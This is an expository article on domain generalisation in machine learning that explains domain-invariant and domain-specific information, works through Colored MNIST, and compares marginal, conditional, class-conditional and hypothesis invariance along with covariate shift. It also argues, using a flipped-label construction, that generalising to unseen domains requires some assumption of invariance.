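# Domain-invariant and domain-specific information in domain generalisation, and why some invariance must be assumed

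## Domains, and the two kinds of information in their data

In domain generalisation, a machine learning model is trained on labelled data from several sources and must then make predictions on data from a source not used in training. Each source is a domain. Formally, a domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y, which specifies how often each pair of input and label occurs. For example, the scans from one hospital and their diagnoses form a domain. A second hospital may have a different scanner, older patients and radiologists with different habits. Its scans and diagnoses then form a second domain, although the task is the same.

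The learner receives a set of labelled examples from each of several training domains, also called source domains or environments. It receives no data from the unseen domain, or target domain, where people will use the model. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2021) rules out even unlabelled inputs from there. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Domain adaptation, a neighbouring field, allows the distribution to change but gives the learner unlabelled data from the new domain.

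A model can easily encounter data from a different distribution than its training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program that learns from United Nations documents. The statistics of the text stay the same if users give it more of these documents, but they shift if users type their own requests, with colloquial phrases and shorter sentences. Good results on the documents then no longer guarantee good results on the requests.

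### Early history

The problem took its current form in the early 2010s. In 2011, Blanchard, Lee and Scott asked in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* how to label a new data set using several labelled sets from similar distributions. They had in mind measurements that vary for biological or technical reasons. In flow cytometry, for example, which measures the properties of single cells, readings for the same type of cell differ somewhat from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain.

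Their formulation was slightly more permissive than the later one, because the unlabelled test set is available at prediction time and the prediction rule may use the whole set. Ten years later, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) still required only that no *labelled* data be available for the future problem.

*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) compares domain generalisation with transfer learning, which uses knowledge from earlier tasks to help with a new task that has little data. It treats domain generalisation as the case where the learner knows nothing about the new task during training. Its method transforms the features so that their distributions are similar in all training domains, while preserving the relation between features and labels. The hope is that whatever the training domains have in common will also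 hold in a new domain. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) counts this method among the earliest work on invariant features.

### Invariant and specific information

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a collection of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in the desert. A neural network can do well on these photographs by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach, which a person would easily recognise.

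In these photographs, the outline of the animal and the background both help to predict the label. The outline has the same relation to the label "cow" in every country, so it is an example of domain-invariant information, which stays the same across all domains of interest. The background is domain-specific, because its relation to the label varies. In one country 80% of the cow pictures may show green pasture, in another 90%, and in a third most of the cows may stand in city streets.

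*Bayesian Domain Invariant Learning via Posterior Generalization of Parameter Distributions* (Shen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) expresses this distinction by assuming that a domain D has two independent sufficient statistics, D^c and D^v. A sufficient statistic is a summary that loses nothing relevant, and here the two together preserve everything in the domain. D^c is the domain-invariant information, whose distribution p(D^c) stays constant across domains, and D^v is the rest, whose distribution p(D^v) changes. Without D^v, all domains would be alike and ordinary learning would be enough.

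Shen and colleagues deliberately keep the notation abstract, so D^c need not be a particular set of features, such as the outputs of certain units in a network. Features that stay the same across domains belong to D^c or follow from it, but a feature that varies may contain both invariant and domain-specific information. A method that discards every varying feature can therefore lose part of D^c.

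### A worked example: Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, the standard small example in this field, from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image first gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. This label is then flipped with probability 0.25 to produce the final label, which the model must predict. Finally, the image is coloured red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that a certain share of images get the opposite colour, and only this share differs between domains.

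| | One training domain | Other training domain | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The most common way to train a model on such data is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the examples from all training domains, ignores which domain each came from, and looks for the model with the smallest average error. For N training domains of equal size the quantity to minimise is

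R(f) = (1/N) × [R_1(f) + … + R_N(f)],

where R_i(f) is the expected error of the model f in domain i.

To see which rule ERM learns, we can sort the images by whether shape and colour each indicate the correct label. Colour indicates the correct label for (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85% of the pooled training images. Given the label, shape and colour err independently, so the share of images in each group is the product of the separate shares for shape and colour.

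| Shape | Colour | Pooled training data | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% |
| wrong | right | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% |
| right | wrong | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% | 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% | 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5% |

When shape and colour indicate the same label, the best prediction is that label. They conflict in the middle two rows, which make up 32.5% of the training images. Colour indicates the correct label in 21.25 / 32.5, or about 65%, of these conflicts. The most accurate rule on the training data therefore always predicts the label indicated by colour, and its accuracy is 63.75% + 21.25% = 85%. On the unseen domain, the same rule is correct in only 7.5% + 2.5% = 10% of cases, far worse than a coin toss. A rule that uses only shape would have scored 75% in all three domains,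 but ERM does not select it because 75% is less than the colour rule's 85% on the training data.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the problem to these two bits, shape and colour, and worked out what ERM learns under the square loss (half the squared distance between prediction and label, with labels −1 and 1). The output has a magnitude of about 0.89 when shape and colour agree, and about 0.31, with the sign that colour indicates, when they conflict. Shape therefore affects the model's confidence but never its decision. In the unseen domain this predictor has a loss of 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs 0 and 0.375 for the shape-only predictor.

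Real networks reach accuracies close to the calculated ones. Arjovsky and colleagues trained one with ERM on the coloured images and measured 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the unseen one. The training accuracy is slightly above 85%, presumably because the network also memorised some individual images. The same training on greyscale copies gave 73.5% and 73.0%, respectively.

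More data would not fix this, because the calculation above already uses exact probabilities, as if the learner had infinitely many images from each training domain. Arjovsky points out that the cow photographs are different. The outline of a cow predicts the label perfectly and the pasture only 90% of the time, so with unlimited data ERM would rely on the outline. In that case, the problem comes from limited data and from networks with more parameters than examples. Colored MNIST is harder by design, since randomly flipping a quarter of the labels makes shape the weaker cue in both training domains.

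A representation is the set of features Z that a model computes from an input before a final step, the classifier, turns them into a label. A representation of a coloured digit may contain both shape and colour, in which case ERM fits a classifier that relies on colour. If it contains only shape, no classifier applied to it can rely on colour. Much of the work on domain generalisation is about how to learn a shape-only representation without specifying in advance that colour is the misleading feature.

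Colour is a spurious feature here because its relation to the label in the training domains does not carry over to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues informally call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on where people will use the model. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in every domain where people used the model, it would be a good feature, and ERM's reliance on it would be justified.

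The example also fits the notation of Shen and colleagues. D^c is the pair of shape and label, whose joint distribution is the same in all three domains. D^v is whether the colour agrees with the label, which is independent of shape and label and happens with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1 depending on the domain. D^v cannot be the colour itself, because colour and shape both follow the label and so are not independent of each other. Nobody can determine D^v from a new image alone, since checking the agreement requires the label.

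### Usefulness and invariance are separate matters

Domain-specific information can be useful for prediction. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in all three domains. Even in the unseen domain, someone who knew that the colours were reversed could answer "1" for green and "0" for red and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% using shape. The learner is missing only which colour goes with which label in that domain.

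In other cases, domain-specific information may help without any such reversal. Bui and colleagues consider a model trained on sketches and photographs to tell dogs from fish. The sketches show only the animal, while the photographs also show a house behind the dog or the ocean around the fish. This background appears in only one of the two domains, but it could well improve predictions in a new domain that also has backgrounds, particularly where the animal is hard to make out. They concede that it may not be relevant there.

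Invariance does not make information useful either. A rule that ignores the image and always answers "1" performs equally well in every domain of Colored MNIST, but it is right only half the time. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about a regression that uses no features, which is invariant but predicts very little.

Whether a model should use colour also depends on how success is measured. Arjovsky judges a model by its worst domain. If colour may agree with the label at any rate from 0% to 100%, the colour rule's accuracy can fall to 0%, so the shape rule is better because its accuracy stays at 75%. The colour rule can still be better on average over domains. If colour is right 85% of the time in nine out of ten future domains and 10% of the time in the tenth, the colour rule averages 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 10% = 77.5%, slightly more than the shape rule. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024),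 in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, consider the average too fragile and the worst case too cautious. They instead require the gap between the error on the training domains and the error on the test domains to be small with high probability.

The word "invariant" can also mislead, because it is used in two senses. Bui and colleagues, like many others, call features domain-invariant if their distribution is the same across the *training* domains, because a learner can compare only those domains. Shen and colleagues define D^c by what stays constant in any domain, which is the sense that matters to the people who will use the model. They acknowledge, however, that in practice domain generalisation methods learn only what the training domains share.

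A small change to Colored MNIST shows how much the two senses can differ. In the original version, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, and this difference is the only sign that colour is unreliable. ERM cannot use the difference because it pools the domains, which leaves a single agreement rate of 85%. If colour instead agrees with the label 85% of the time in both training domains, it is as stable as shape in the training data and predicts the label better. Colour is then a spuriously invariant feature, meaning one that looks invariant across the training domains but changes in an unseen one. Even with unlimited images from each training domain, a learner that compared the two would find no evidence that colour is unreliable, yet colour could agree with the label only 10% of the time in the unseen domain.

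## Stating what is assumed to stay the same

A claim that a feature is invariant is incomplete unless it specifies which distribution stays the same. A feature's frequency in each domain, its frequency among examples with a given label, and its relation to the label can each stay the same while the others change. Papers on domain generalisation use "invariant" for all three. Bui and colleagues apply it to the distribution of the features, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues mean that the same classifier is best in every domain. A feature can be invariant in either sense without being invariant in the other.

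### Four definitions

Let Z be the representation, Y the label, and P_d a probability in domain d. The definitions below compare any two domains of interest, d and e.

- Marginal invariance: P_d(Z) = P_e(Z). Each feature value is equally common in both domains.
- Conditional invariance: P_d(Y | Z) = P_e(Y | Z). A given feature value goes with each label equally often in both domains.
- Class-conditional invariance: P_d(Z | Y) = P_e(Z | Y). Examples that share a label have the same mix of feature values in both domains.
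- Hypothesis invariance: argmax_y P_d(Y = y | Z) = argmax_y P_e(Y = y | Z). The most likely label for a given feature value is the same in both domains, although its probability may differ.

The names for marginal and conditional invariance vary. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) call them "covariate-alignment" and "concept-alignment", respectively, in *Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*.

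Wang, Loog and van Gemert (2020), in *Respecting Domain Relations*, proposed hypothesis invariance because they found marginal and class-conditional invariance too strict. They draw three domains whose features lie at different places along a line. One threshold separates the two classes in all three domains, even though P(Z | Y) and P(Y | Z) both differ between them. Aligning the three domains' features would gain nothing and could remove useful information. For example, if each domain contains digits rotated by a different angle, the order of the angles may help the learner classify digits at an angle it has never seen, and alignment removes that order. Wang and colleagues add that a classifier can make consistent predictions across domains and still be wrong in all of them.

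Arjovsky and colleagues start from the classifier instead. Their representation must allow a single classifier to be optimal in all domains. What this requires depends on the measure of error. For two labels and the cross-entropy loss, which scores predicted probabilities, it amounts to conditional invariance on the feature values that the domains share. If one only counts mistakes, it amounts to hypothesis invariance. Under squared error, only the expected value of Y given Z has to be the same in all domains. In their regression example, Y equals X₁ plus noise, and both X₁ and the noise have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ in both domains, so X₁ meets the requirement, although P(X₁) and P(Y | X₁) both differ between domains.

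### The definitions applied to Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label at a different rate in each domain, but the two labels are always about equally common. If a is the rate of agreement, the share of red images is therefore about 0.5 × a + 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.5 for any a.

| | One training domain | Other training domain | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(red) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
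| P(Y = 1 given red) | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| P(red given Y = 1) | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Most likely label of a red image | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape and colour indicate the same label | 70% | 65% | 30% |

Shape passes all four tests because its relation to the label is identical in the three domains. Colour passes the marginal test, so comparing feature distributions alone does not rule it out. In the last row, shape and colour agree with each other at different rates across the domains, so a representation that contains both fails the marginal test. A learner that requires exact marginal invariance must therefore drop one of them, and it would drop shape because colour is more accurate in training.

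In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so it fails both the conditional test and the class-conditional test. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore concede that methods which match P(Z | Y) across domains could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as their own method does.

Colour violates hypothesis invariance only when the unseen domain is included in the comparison. The most likely label of a red image is 1 in both training domains, so a learner that sees only those domains finds no violation. The probability of that label differs between the two domains, which is the only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable, but the definition allows this difference. Wang and colleagues' training method is stricter than their definition because it pushes the predicted probabilities together, not only the predicted labels.

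### How the definitions are related

Bayes' rule connects the distributions:

P_d(Y | Z) = P_d(Z | Y) × P_d(Y) / P_d(Z).

If the label frequencies P(Y) are the same in every domain and class-conditional invariance holds, the numerator in Bayes' rule is the same in every domain. So is the denominator, because it is the sum of the numerators over all labels. Marginal, conditional and hypothesis invariance all follow.

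Marginal invariance alone does not guarantee hypothesis invariance, even when label frequencies agree. Colour in Colored MNIST is a counterexample. Wang and colleagues write that domain-invariant representations, by which they mean marginally or class-conditionally invariant ones, are enough for hypothesis invariance when label frequencies agree, but this is true only of class-conditional invariance.

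Once label frequencies differ, class-conditional and conditional invariance usually exclude each other. Imagine a symptom that 75% of sick people and 25% of healthy people have at every hospital, which makes it class-conditionally invariant. At a hospital where half of the patients are sick, 75% of those with the symptom are sick and 25% of those without it. At a hospital where 90% are sick, the figures are

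0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 96% with the symptom, and

0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 75% without it.

The symptom therefore fails the conditional test. It also fails the hypothesis test, because the best guess at the second hospital is "sick" for every patient. Wang and colleagues present hypothesis invariance as a way to cope with changing label frequencies, but in this example it can work only while the share of sick patients stays between 25% and 75%. Outside this range, one of the two best guesses changes.

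The opposite case arises if 80% of the images in a new domain of Colored MNIST show a high digit (5 to 9), instead of 50%. The label still comes from the digit by the same random flips, so a high digit still has label 1 with probability 75%, and shape remains conditionally invariant. But among the images with label 1, the share of high digits rises from 75% to 0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 92%. A learner that required class-conditional invariance would therefore discard shape, the one reliable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version for noisy labels. If only the distribution of the inputs changes, then for almost all pairs of input distributions, class-conditional matching rules out every non-trivial representation that has a stable relation to the label.

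Which assumption is plausible depends on how the labels are produced. Arjovsky and colleagues cite a view of Bernhard Schölkopf, a researcher on causality in machine learning, that P(Y | X) is often stable when the input causes the label and often varies when the label causes the input. If people label a photograph by what they see in it, the photograph causes the label. If the input is an X-ray image and the label is a biopsy result, the tumour causes the image, and P(X | Y) is the better candidate for what stays the same. The direction is not always obvious. For handwritten digits, Schölkopf regards the pixels as an effect of the digit the writer had in mind, but a student in the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* replies that most image labels are human annotations of finished pictures.

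### Marginal invariance when label frequencies differ

Marginal invariance can force a model to make mistakes that it would not otherwise make. Take two domains with 50% and 90% positive examples, and a representation with exactly the same distribution in both. Whatever classifier one applies to it, the classifier predicts "positive" for the same share q of the examples in both domains. In a domain where the true share of positives is p, the error rate is at least |p − q|, because the predicted and the true share can differ only through mistakes. Hence

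error₁ + error₂ ≥ |0.5 − q| + |0.9 − q| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier that makes no mistakes in the first domain has q = 0.5, so it errs on at least 40% of the examples in the second. This holds even if the original inputs determine the label perfectly in both domains, in which case a model trained without alignment might have made no mistakes. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same two frequencies and state that accuracy in the second domain is at most 20%, but the argument supports a limit of 60%, which a classifier can reach if all its positive predictions there are correct.

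Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½ × [d(Y) − d(Z)]².

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. d(Y) compares the label distributions of the two domains and d(Z) their feature distributions, and the bound applies when d(Y) is at least as large as d(Z). With 50% and 90% positives and exact alignment, the right-hand side is only about 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 from direct counting. The formula is useful because it also covers partial alignment, and the more closely the features match, the higher the minimum combined error it guarantees. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align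 features and minimise the training error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

Both papers concern domain adaptation, where the learner can align a training domain with the new one. In domain generalisation, the learner aligns the training domains with each other. The minimum error then applies to any two training domains with different label frequencies, and it also applies to the unseen domain if the alignment extends to that domain.

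Equal label frequencies do not make marginal invariance safe either. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single number x as input. In the first domain, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −1/2. In the second, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 3/2. All values in each range are equally likely, so half the labels are 1 in each domain, and the rule "1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes. A representation that adds 1 to x in the first domain and subtracts 1 in the second spreads the features of both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so marginal invariance holds exactly. But the feature value 0.8 comes from −0.2 in the first domain, with label 1, and from 1.8 in the second, with label 0. The labels conflict in this way at every feature value, so any classifier that uses these features is wrong in exactly one domain at each value, and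 its error rates in the two domains sum to 1.

A representation that instead replaced x by 2 − x in the second domain would also give the features the same distribution in both domains, and the labels would match as well. The distribution of the features therefore does not distinguish the good alignment from the bad one.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, USPS (postal digits) and SVHN (house numbers), three collections of digit images with different label frequencies, using a method that aligns features between a labelled collection and an unlabelled one. In four pairings, accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose in fewer than ten iterations, then declined gradually while accuracy on the labelled one kept rising. The decline is consistent with the bound, but equally consistent with an alignment that matched the wrong classes, as in the interval example. The experiment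 does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Limiting invariance to what accuracy allows

In real data, label frequencies often differ between domains. *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) gives the example of WISDM, a set of motion-sensor recordings in which each user is a domain and each activity a label. Some unathletic users avoided jogging and climbing stairs, and the first participants could not perform activities that the organisers added later. Knowing that a recording shows jogging therefore makes some users more likely than others, so a representation that allows accurate predictions of the activity must contain some information about the domain.

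Akuzawa and colleagues ask how much of it the representation can hide. They measure invariance by the conditional entropy H(D | Z), the average uncertainty, in bits, about the domain D that remains for someone who sees the features. Full marginal invariance means H(D | Z) = H(D), so that the features reveal nothing. The properties of entropy give

H(D | Z) ≤ H(D, Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) + H(D | Y, Z) ≤ H(Y | Z) + H(D | Y).

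If the features determine the label, H(Y | Z) is zero and H(D | Z) cannot exceed H(D | Y). Akuzawa and colleagues call this maximum the accuracy-constrained domain invariance. At this maximum, the features carry only as much information about the domain as the label does. For two domains of equal size with 50% and 90% positive labels, H(D) is 1 bit and H(D | Y) is about 0.85 bits, so features that determine the label must carry at least about 0.15 bits of information about the domain.

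The features reach this maximum exactly when they carry no further information about the domain once the label is known, which is class-conditional invariance. For labels without noise, the sensible limit on marginal invariance is therefore a class-conditionally invariant representation.

Noise in the labels weakens the conflict between invariance and accuracy. Akuzawa and colleagues prove that full marginal invariance and the best possible accuracy cannot both be achieved if the label reveals more about the domain than H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the label that remains when the whole input is known. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels, as in Colored MNIST, makes H(Y | X) about 0.81 bits, far more than 0.15 bits. The theorem then no longer guarantees a conflict, although one may still occur.

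Their method, AFLAC, trains a second network to predict the domain from the features. Earlier methods train the features so that such a network cannot predict the domain. AFLAC instead trains them so that the network's output equals the share of each domain among the training examples with the same label. In the case with 50% and 90% positives, the output should be 36% and 64% for a positive example and 83% and 17% for a negative one.

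Akuzawa and colleagues compared this limited invariance with full marginal invariance, changing only the method's goal. The table gives average accuracies on unseen domains.

| Data | Ordinary training | Full invariance | Limited invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits with unequal label frequencies | 92.3% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 67.4% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
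| WISDM (motion sensors) | 84.0% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP (emotion in speech) | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

Limited invariance did better than full invariance in every case, but by less than one percentage point. The results for individual digits are more informative about the cause. Akuzawa and colleagues varied the frequency of the digits 0 to 4 between domains and kept that of 5 to 9 constant. If unequal frequencies are the problem, limited invariance should help mainly with 0 to 4. It did so in two of the three versions of the data set. The relative gains in the F-measure, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, were 3.6% for 0 to 4 and 1.9% for 5 to 9 in one version, and 4.5% and −0.2% in the other. In the third version, which had a milder imbalance, 0 to 4 gained less (1.2%) than 5 to 9 (1.6%).

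### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is the assumption that P(X) changes between domains while P(Y | X) stays the same. This is conditional invariance where the representation is the whole input, Z = X. The photographs of cows fit this assumption, since the same picture would get the same label in any country and only the mix of pictures changes. In principle, a model then does not need to learn which part of the input to ignore, because ERM with a flexible model and unlimited data would find the correct rule for every kind of input that occurs in training.

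Colored MNIST violates the assumption, because a red image of a high digit has label 1 with probability 96% and 92% in the two training domains but 25% in the unseen one. No rule that uses the whole image is optimal in all three domains, and the learner must discard colour to obtain a stable relation between digit and label.

Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) is the same in every domain, but P(Y | Z) can still differ if the representation Z discards part of the input X. In the example with the intervals, a single rule labels both domains correctly, so covariate shift holds, yet after the wrong alignment every feature value has opposite labels in the two domains. Bui and colleagues combine marginal invariance with covariate shift of the inputs, but P(Y | Z) can still change when both conditions hold. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error in a new domain is at most the sum of the error in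 the training domain, the distance between the two input distributions, and the average disagreement between the two labelling rules. Covariate shift makes the disagreement zero for inputs, but when the bound is applied to features, the rules must agree on the features for that term to be zero.

If P(Y | Z) is stable across domains, the best classifier based on Z stays the same, but its accuracy may change. Nguyen and colleagues describe a feature with two values. In both domains, 90% of examples with the value 0 have label 0, but only 51% of examples with the value 1 have label 1. If 90% of the examples in the training domain have the value 0, the best classifier for this feature has an error rate of 13.9%. In a new domain where only 10% have the value 0, the same classifier is still the best one, but its error rate is 45.1% because examples with the value 1, which are harder to classify,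 are more common.

### Choosing an assumption

| Assumption | What may change between domains | A case where it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance, P(Z) | The relation between features and labels | One hospital has 50% positive cases and another 90% |
| Conditional invariance, P(Y given Z) | The frequency of the features, and with it that of the labels | A disease looks the same everywhere but is much more common in some places |
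| Class-conditional invariance, P(Z given Y) | The frequency of the labels | People label photographs by the same rules, but the mix of photographs differs |
| Hypothesis invariance, most likely label | The probabilities, as long as the most likely label stays the same | A doctor needs the probability of a tumour to decide on a biopsy |
| Covariate shift, P(Y given X) | The frequency of the inputs | The same red digit usually has label 1 in one domain and label 0 in another |

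## Why generalisation needs an assumption of invariance

Every assumption considered so far is wrong for some data, but Shen and colleagues argue that it is impossible to do without one. In an appendix, they defend their division of a domain into invariant information D^c and domain-specific information D^v. They write that domain generalisation would have no solution without D^c, and that there would be no need for further generalisation without D^v. They add that a learner must also be able to separate the two.

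The claim about D^v is true almost by definition, since the problem is ordinary supervised learning if the domains are identical. The claim about D^c is less obvious, and Shen and colleagues assert it in one sentence without a proof. They also don't say whether a solution needs good accuracy in every domain or only on average. Others treat the claim as self-evident. Arjovsky calls the problem "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand", and *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) starts from the premise that no predictor can have a guarantee if training and test domains may differ arbitrarily. A short argument proves the claim about D^c for problems with two labels.

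### Domains with flipped labels

Take any domain P with labels 0 and 1. Its twin P′ has the same inputs, but every label is the opposite one:

P′(X = x, Y = y) = P(X = x, Y = 1 − y).

A rule that classifies an input correctly in P misclassifies the same input in P′, and vice versa. A rule with accuracy p in P therefore has accuracy 1 − p in P′, so every rule averages 50% across the two. The following accuracies are for the unseen domain of Colored MNIST and its twin.

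| Rule | Unseen domain | Its twin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Follow colour | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Always answer "1" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Now suppose that every possible unseen domain has a twin that is also possible and equally likely. The learner chooses its rule from the training data, which are the same whichever twin it meets later. The rule is therefore the same too, and its expected accuracy on the unseen domain is 50%. This holds however many training domains there are, however many images each contains and however large the network is. For example, shape could agree with the label 75% of the time in a thousand training domains and 25% of the time in the next one.

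With k labels instead of two, we can make k versions of the domain by shifting every label by 0, 1, …, k − 1 places, wrapping around after the last label. For each input, exactly one version has the label that the rule predicts. The rule's accuracies on the k versions therefore sum to 100%, and their average is 1/k, or 10% for the ten digits.

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) give a worst-case version of this argument. For any rule a method produces, there could be an unseen domain where the correct label is always the opposite of the rule's answer, so its error there is 100%. They conclude that the set of possible domains must be restricted in some way.

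Training data can help on unseen domains only if we assume that some of them are impossible, or at least less likely than their twins, which are the same domains with the labels flipped. Conditional invariance is one such assumption. If a high digit has label 1 with probability 75% in every domain of Colored MNIST, a domain's twin is impossible, because the probability there would be 25%. Hypothesis invariance of shape also excludes the twin, since flipping the labels changes the most likely label. Class-conditional invariance excludes it if the two labels have different feature distributions, because flipping the labels swaps these distributions.

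Marginal invariance, by contrast, never excludes a twin. Flipping the labels does not change the inputs, so P(Z) is the same in both domains for every representation Z. The two domains share their entire input distribution, which is invariant information in the sense of Shen and colleagues, but no learner can tell from it which labels are right. The invariant information must therefore concern the relation between inputs and labels. For the same reason, unlabelled images from the new domain would not show which labels are right, so domain adaptation also needs an assumption about labels.

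### Comparison with ordinary learning

The no-free-lunch theorem for ordinary learning relies on a similar symmetry. Suppose an input can take four values and the learner has seen the labels of three. If any labelling is possible, half of the labellings that fit the data label the fourth value 0 and half label it 1, so no method can do better than guessing. The usual remedy is to consider only certain rules, such as linear ones.

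In ordinary learning, however, a larger sample makes it less likely that one of the four values first appears after training. In domain generalisation, even unlimited data from the training domains do not determine the labels in the unseen domain. This is true even for inputs that occurred in training, because their relation to the label may have changed.

Restricting the set of rules is not enough either, because the flipping argument also applies to linear rules. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) studies learners that observe some regions of the input space before others. Its main example is sequence models generalising to longer sequences. Whether such a learner can have a guarantee depends on the combination of the set of rules and the order in which it observes the regions.

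### A shared labelling rule may not be enough

Covariate shift assumes that P(Y | X) is the same in every domain. This rules out flipped labels for inputs that occur in training, but it does not restrict which labels unseen inputs can have. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) shows how much this limitation matters.

Ruan and colleagues give the learner the exact distribution of one training domain, so a small sample cannot cause any failure. The learner chooses a representation and then a classifier that is optimal for it in the training domain. If several classifiers are equally good there, Ruan and colleagues evaluate the one that does worst in the new domain. They assume that the best prediction for an input is the same in every domain that contains it, and that the same set of best predictions occurs in every domain. If the loss counts only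 mistakes, the second assumption roughly means that every label appears in every domain.

Their result compares the learned representation with a constant one, which maps all inputs to the same value and so always predicts the most common label of the training domain. If the learned representation beats the constant one in some new domain whose inputs do not occur in training, then there are infinitely many other domains that satisfy the same assumptions and fit the same training data, but where the learned representation does worse than the constant one.

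The proof constructs such a domain. Suppose the training domain consists of photographs, 60% of cows and 40% of camels, so that a classifier using the constant representation always predicts "cow". A classifier using the learned representation can do better in a new domain only if it predicts "camel" for some new image, say a charcoal drawing. In the constructed domain, 90% of the images are copies of this drawing, correctly labelled "cow", and the other 10% follow the training distribution. Always predicting "cow" is wrong only for the camel photographs, which are 10% × 40% = 4% of the images. The classifier using the learned representation is wrong on every copy of the drawing, so its error is at least 90%. Covariate shift allows this domain because it does not constrain the label of an image that never occurred in training.

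Ruan and colleagues prove this version for classification accuracy, with discrete inputs and a training domain that has a single most common label. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all permissible domains, but the bad domains in its proof are artificial, and it does not show that such domains are common in practice. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the theorem may explain why domain generalisation methods had failed to beat ERM on standard benchmarks. However, the theorem also applies to ERM, which does far better than a constant answer on such benchmarks. In tests by Shen and colleagues, for example, ERM reached 58.9% on OfficeHome, an image dataset with 65 classes. The domains in OfficeHome are evidently related in ways that the theorem does not assume.

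Ruan and colleagues also prove that a representation is optimal in their setting exactly when it keeps all the information that the best prediction needs and takes the same set of values in every domain. A learner cannot check either condition without information about the new domains, which they propose to obtain from captions. A photograph and a sketch of a dog tend to have similar captions, so a model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, tends to give the two images similar features. This approach instead assumes that the captions preserve what matters for the label and that every kind of caption occurs in every domain.

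Ahuja and colleagues obtain a related result for linear classification. In their setting, the same linear rule determines the label from the invariant features in every domain, and noise then flips the label with the same probability q < 1/2. These features are therefore conditionally invariant by assumption. The learner sees a linear mixture of the invariant features and spurious ones, and can in principle recover both from it. The distributions of both kinds of feature may change arbitrarily between domains.

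Assuming invariance is provably not enough if the invariant features stay within a bounded range in the training domains and a gap separates the two classes. In that case, every deterministic learning method has a domain in which its error exceeds q, the error of the true rule.

An example with one feature and an unknown threshold shows the reason. Suppose a blood marker lies between 1 and 3 in all healthy patients of the training hospitals and between 5 and 7 in all sick ones. Thresholds of 3.5 and 4.5 fit these data equally well. At a new hospital where every patient has a value of 4, all are sick if the true threshold is 3.5 and all are healthy if it is 4.5. Whichever threshold the learner picks, it may be wrong about every patient. If noise flips 10% of the labels, the error can be 90%, compared with 10% for the true rule. In the theorem, there are several features and the boundary passes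 through the origin, so the boundaries that fit the training data differ in angle instead of being shifted.

Support overlap closes this gap by requiring that any values the invariant features take in an unseen domain also occur in the training domains, though their frequencies may differ. A new hospital could then have 90% of its patients between 5 and 7, but it could not have any at 4.

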